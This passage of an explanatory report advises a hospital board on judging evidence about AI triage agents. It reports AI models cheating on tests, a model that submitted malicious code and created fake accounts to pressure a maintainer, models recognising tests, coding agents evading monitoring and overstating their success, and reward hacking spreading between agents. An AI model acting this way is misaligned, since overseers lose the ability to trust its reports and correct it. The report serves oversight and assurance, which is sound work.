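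The rankings also depend on what is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, which matters for an agent that reads messages from patients. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports earlier AISI tests with 475 runs per model. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of its runs, less often than three OpenAI models, which cheated in 11.4% to 14.1%. In Gray Swan's test, however, OpenAI's best models did better than Anthropic's. The two tests used different models and tasks, so both results can be right, but a board can't treat a developer's name as evidence that its models behave well.

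Gray Swan avoids two of the weaknesses in the sepsis example. It keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them, and it publishes every result, so a developer can't hide its failures. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest that covers them. However, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them. Its scores are for the underlying models, and the triage vendor's own instructions and software could make an agent better or worse.

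### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a plain risk score, an AI agent may behave differently when someone is testing it. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

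The problem appeared in nine of 43 runs, which is a high rate, but a small test could have missed it. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after five would have had about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

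AISI and Anthropic differ on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The answer matters to a buyer because better training would make the models safer, while test awareness might only make them look safer until they are deployed.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. This result is encouraging, but it can't rule out sabotage in conditions the test did not reproduce.

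Records of real use avoid part of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severely misrepresented their success in about another 2%. A hospital could read its triage agent's logs in the same way, although the agent would by then be working with patients. The hospital could get some of the same information earlier by letting the agent make recommendations that no one acts on while nurses triage patients as usual.

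### What METR could see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside reviewer can learn when a developer cooperates. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and read internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

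Readers outside the company got much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and could freely share its highest-level conclusions. An outsider can therefore see where evidence is missing but has to trust METR's reading of it.

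The redacted material concerned how fast AI is accelerating AI research, which the hospital group doesn't need to know. But a developer could give the same reason for withholding an alignment test, since the details might help competitors or people trying to get around its safeguards. A buyer would then have little to judge METR's finding by except METR's reputation and independence.

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors have limited time and depend heavily on information from the developer. At higher levels, they have more access and rely less on the developer's claims, and an audit at the fourth should be able to detect deliberate deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as an early goal for the most advanced.

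Such grades would help a buyer distinguish a brief review from a deep investigation. But they rate the audit, so a developer that did badly in a thorough audit could still have a high grade. Purchasing staff might mistake that grade for a high safety score, much as data centre customers once misread SAS 70 reports. The grades also don't address how an auditor behaves when the company it audits can replace it the next year.

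### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on that question comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and air.

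The regulator thought the audit reports so unreliable that it barely used them, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

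The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
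- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below that limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better choice of auditors.

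About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants in the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show which mattered most. The researchers did find some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that the changes support each other, since an auditor facing only repeat checks, for example, would still gain customers from a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

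### What it implies for AI assessors

An AI vendor that picks and pays its certification firm has much the same arrangement as a Gujarat plant had with its auditor under the old system. SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates work this way, although AIUC's insurance business gives it some reason to be strict. Other assessors may be more careful than Gujarat's auditors were, but written penalties for those auditors had little effect while nobody checked their readings.

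The hospital group could copy most of the new system without a regulator. It could choose the laboratory that tests the triage software, pay it the same fee whatever the result, and have a second laboratory rerun a random fifth of the patient records. On the earlier figures, the rerun might add about $12,000 to a $60,000 test. Several hospitals could share the cost and pick the laboratory at random. The vendor would also have less reason to refuse if one test covered all of them.

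Two differences limit the comparison. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant closed or its electricity cut off, whereas a hospital can only take its business elsewhere, which may be hard if the vendor also runs its records system. Engineers agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether an AI agent deceives people. Repeating an alignment test would show that the assessor ran it honestly, but not that it was the right test.

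Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor would visit, and could have run their filters harder that day. The engineering colleges dealt with this by arriving unannounced. Testers of AI agents can't reliably do the same when the model can infer from its surroundings that someone is testing it.

### What a board could rely on today

For a plain risk score, the hospital's directors could rely on a test that its staff, or a laboratory it chose, had run on the hospital's own past patients. The vendor has to supply little more than a working copy of the software. An ISO certificate or a system card for the underlying model adds little to such a test.

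An AI agent needs more kinds of evidence, and none is complete. Public tests such as Gray Swan's can rule out the models that cheat most. System cards list the faults that developers admit. A trial in which nobody acts on the agent's recommendations can show how it handles real patients, and staff can keep reading samples of its logs after it goes live. But no vendor, certification firm or government laboratory can yet assure the board that the agent will behave the same way when it does not expect a test.

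### How evidence goes stale

A test result applies to one version of a model, given particular instructions in a particular setting. Switching models can lower or raise the rate of cheating. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. If the triage vendor switched from Neon to Hydrogen, its agent might cheat more than twice as often while the product kept the same name and certificate.

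A vendor's instructions can change how an agent behaves even if the model stays the same. When Kouremetis added warnings against cheating, the average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording, though the warnings increased cheating in four models. A vendor that rewrites its agent's instructions to make it faster or friendlier has therefore changed the system that the assessor tested.

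A hospital also changes the conditions a vendor tested when it adds other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. If the hospital bought a second agent to manage beds, and it shared a record of completed tasks with the triage agent, a test of the triage agent alone would no longer show how it was likely to behave.

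The hospital's contract could require the vendor to name the exact model version, give notice of any change to the model or its instructions, and let the hospital test again after each change. The hospital could retest a risk score fairly quickly using stored records. Outside assessments of developers take much longer. METR needed eleven weeks for its work at Anthropic, while Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.
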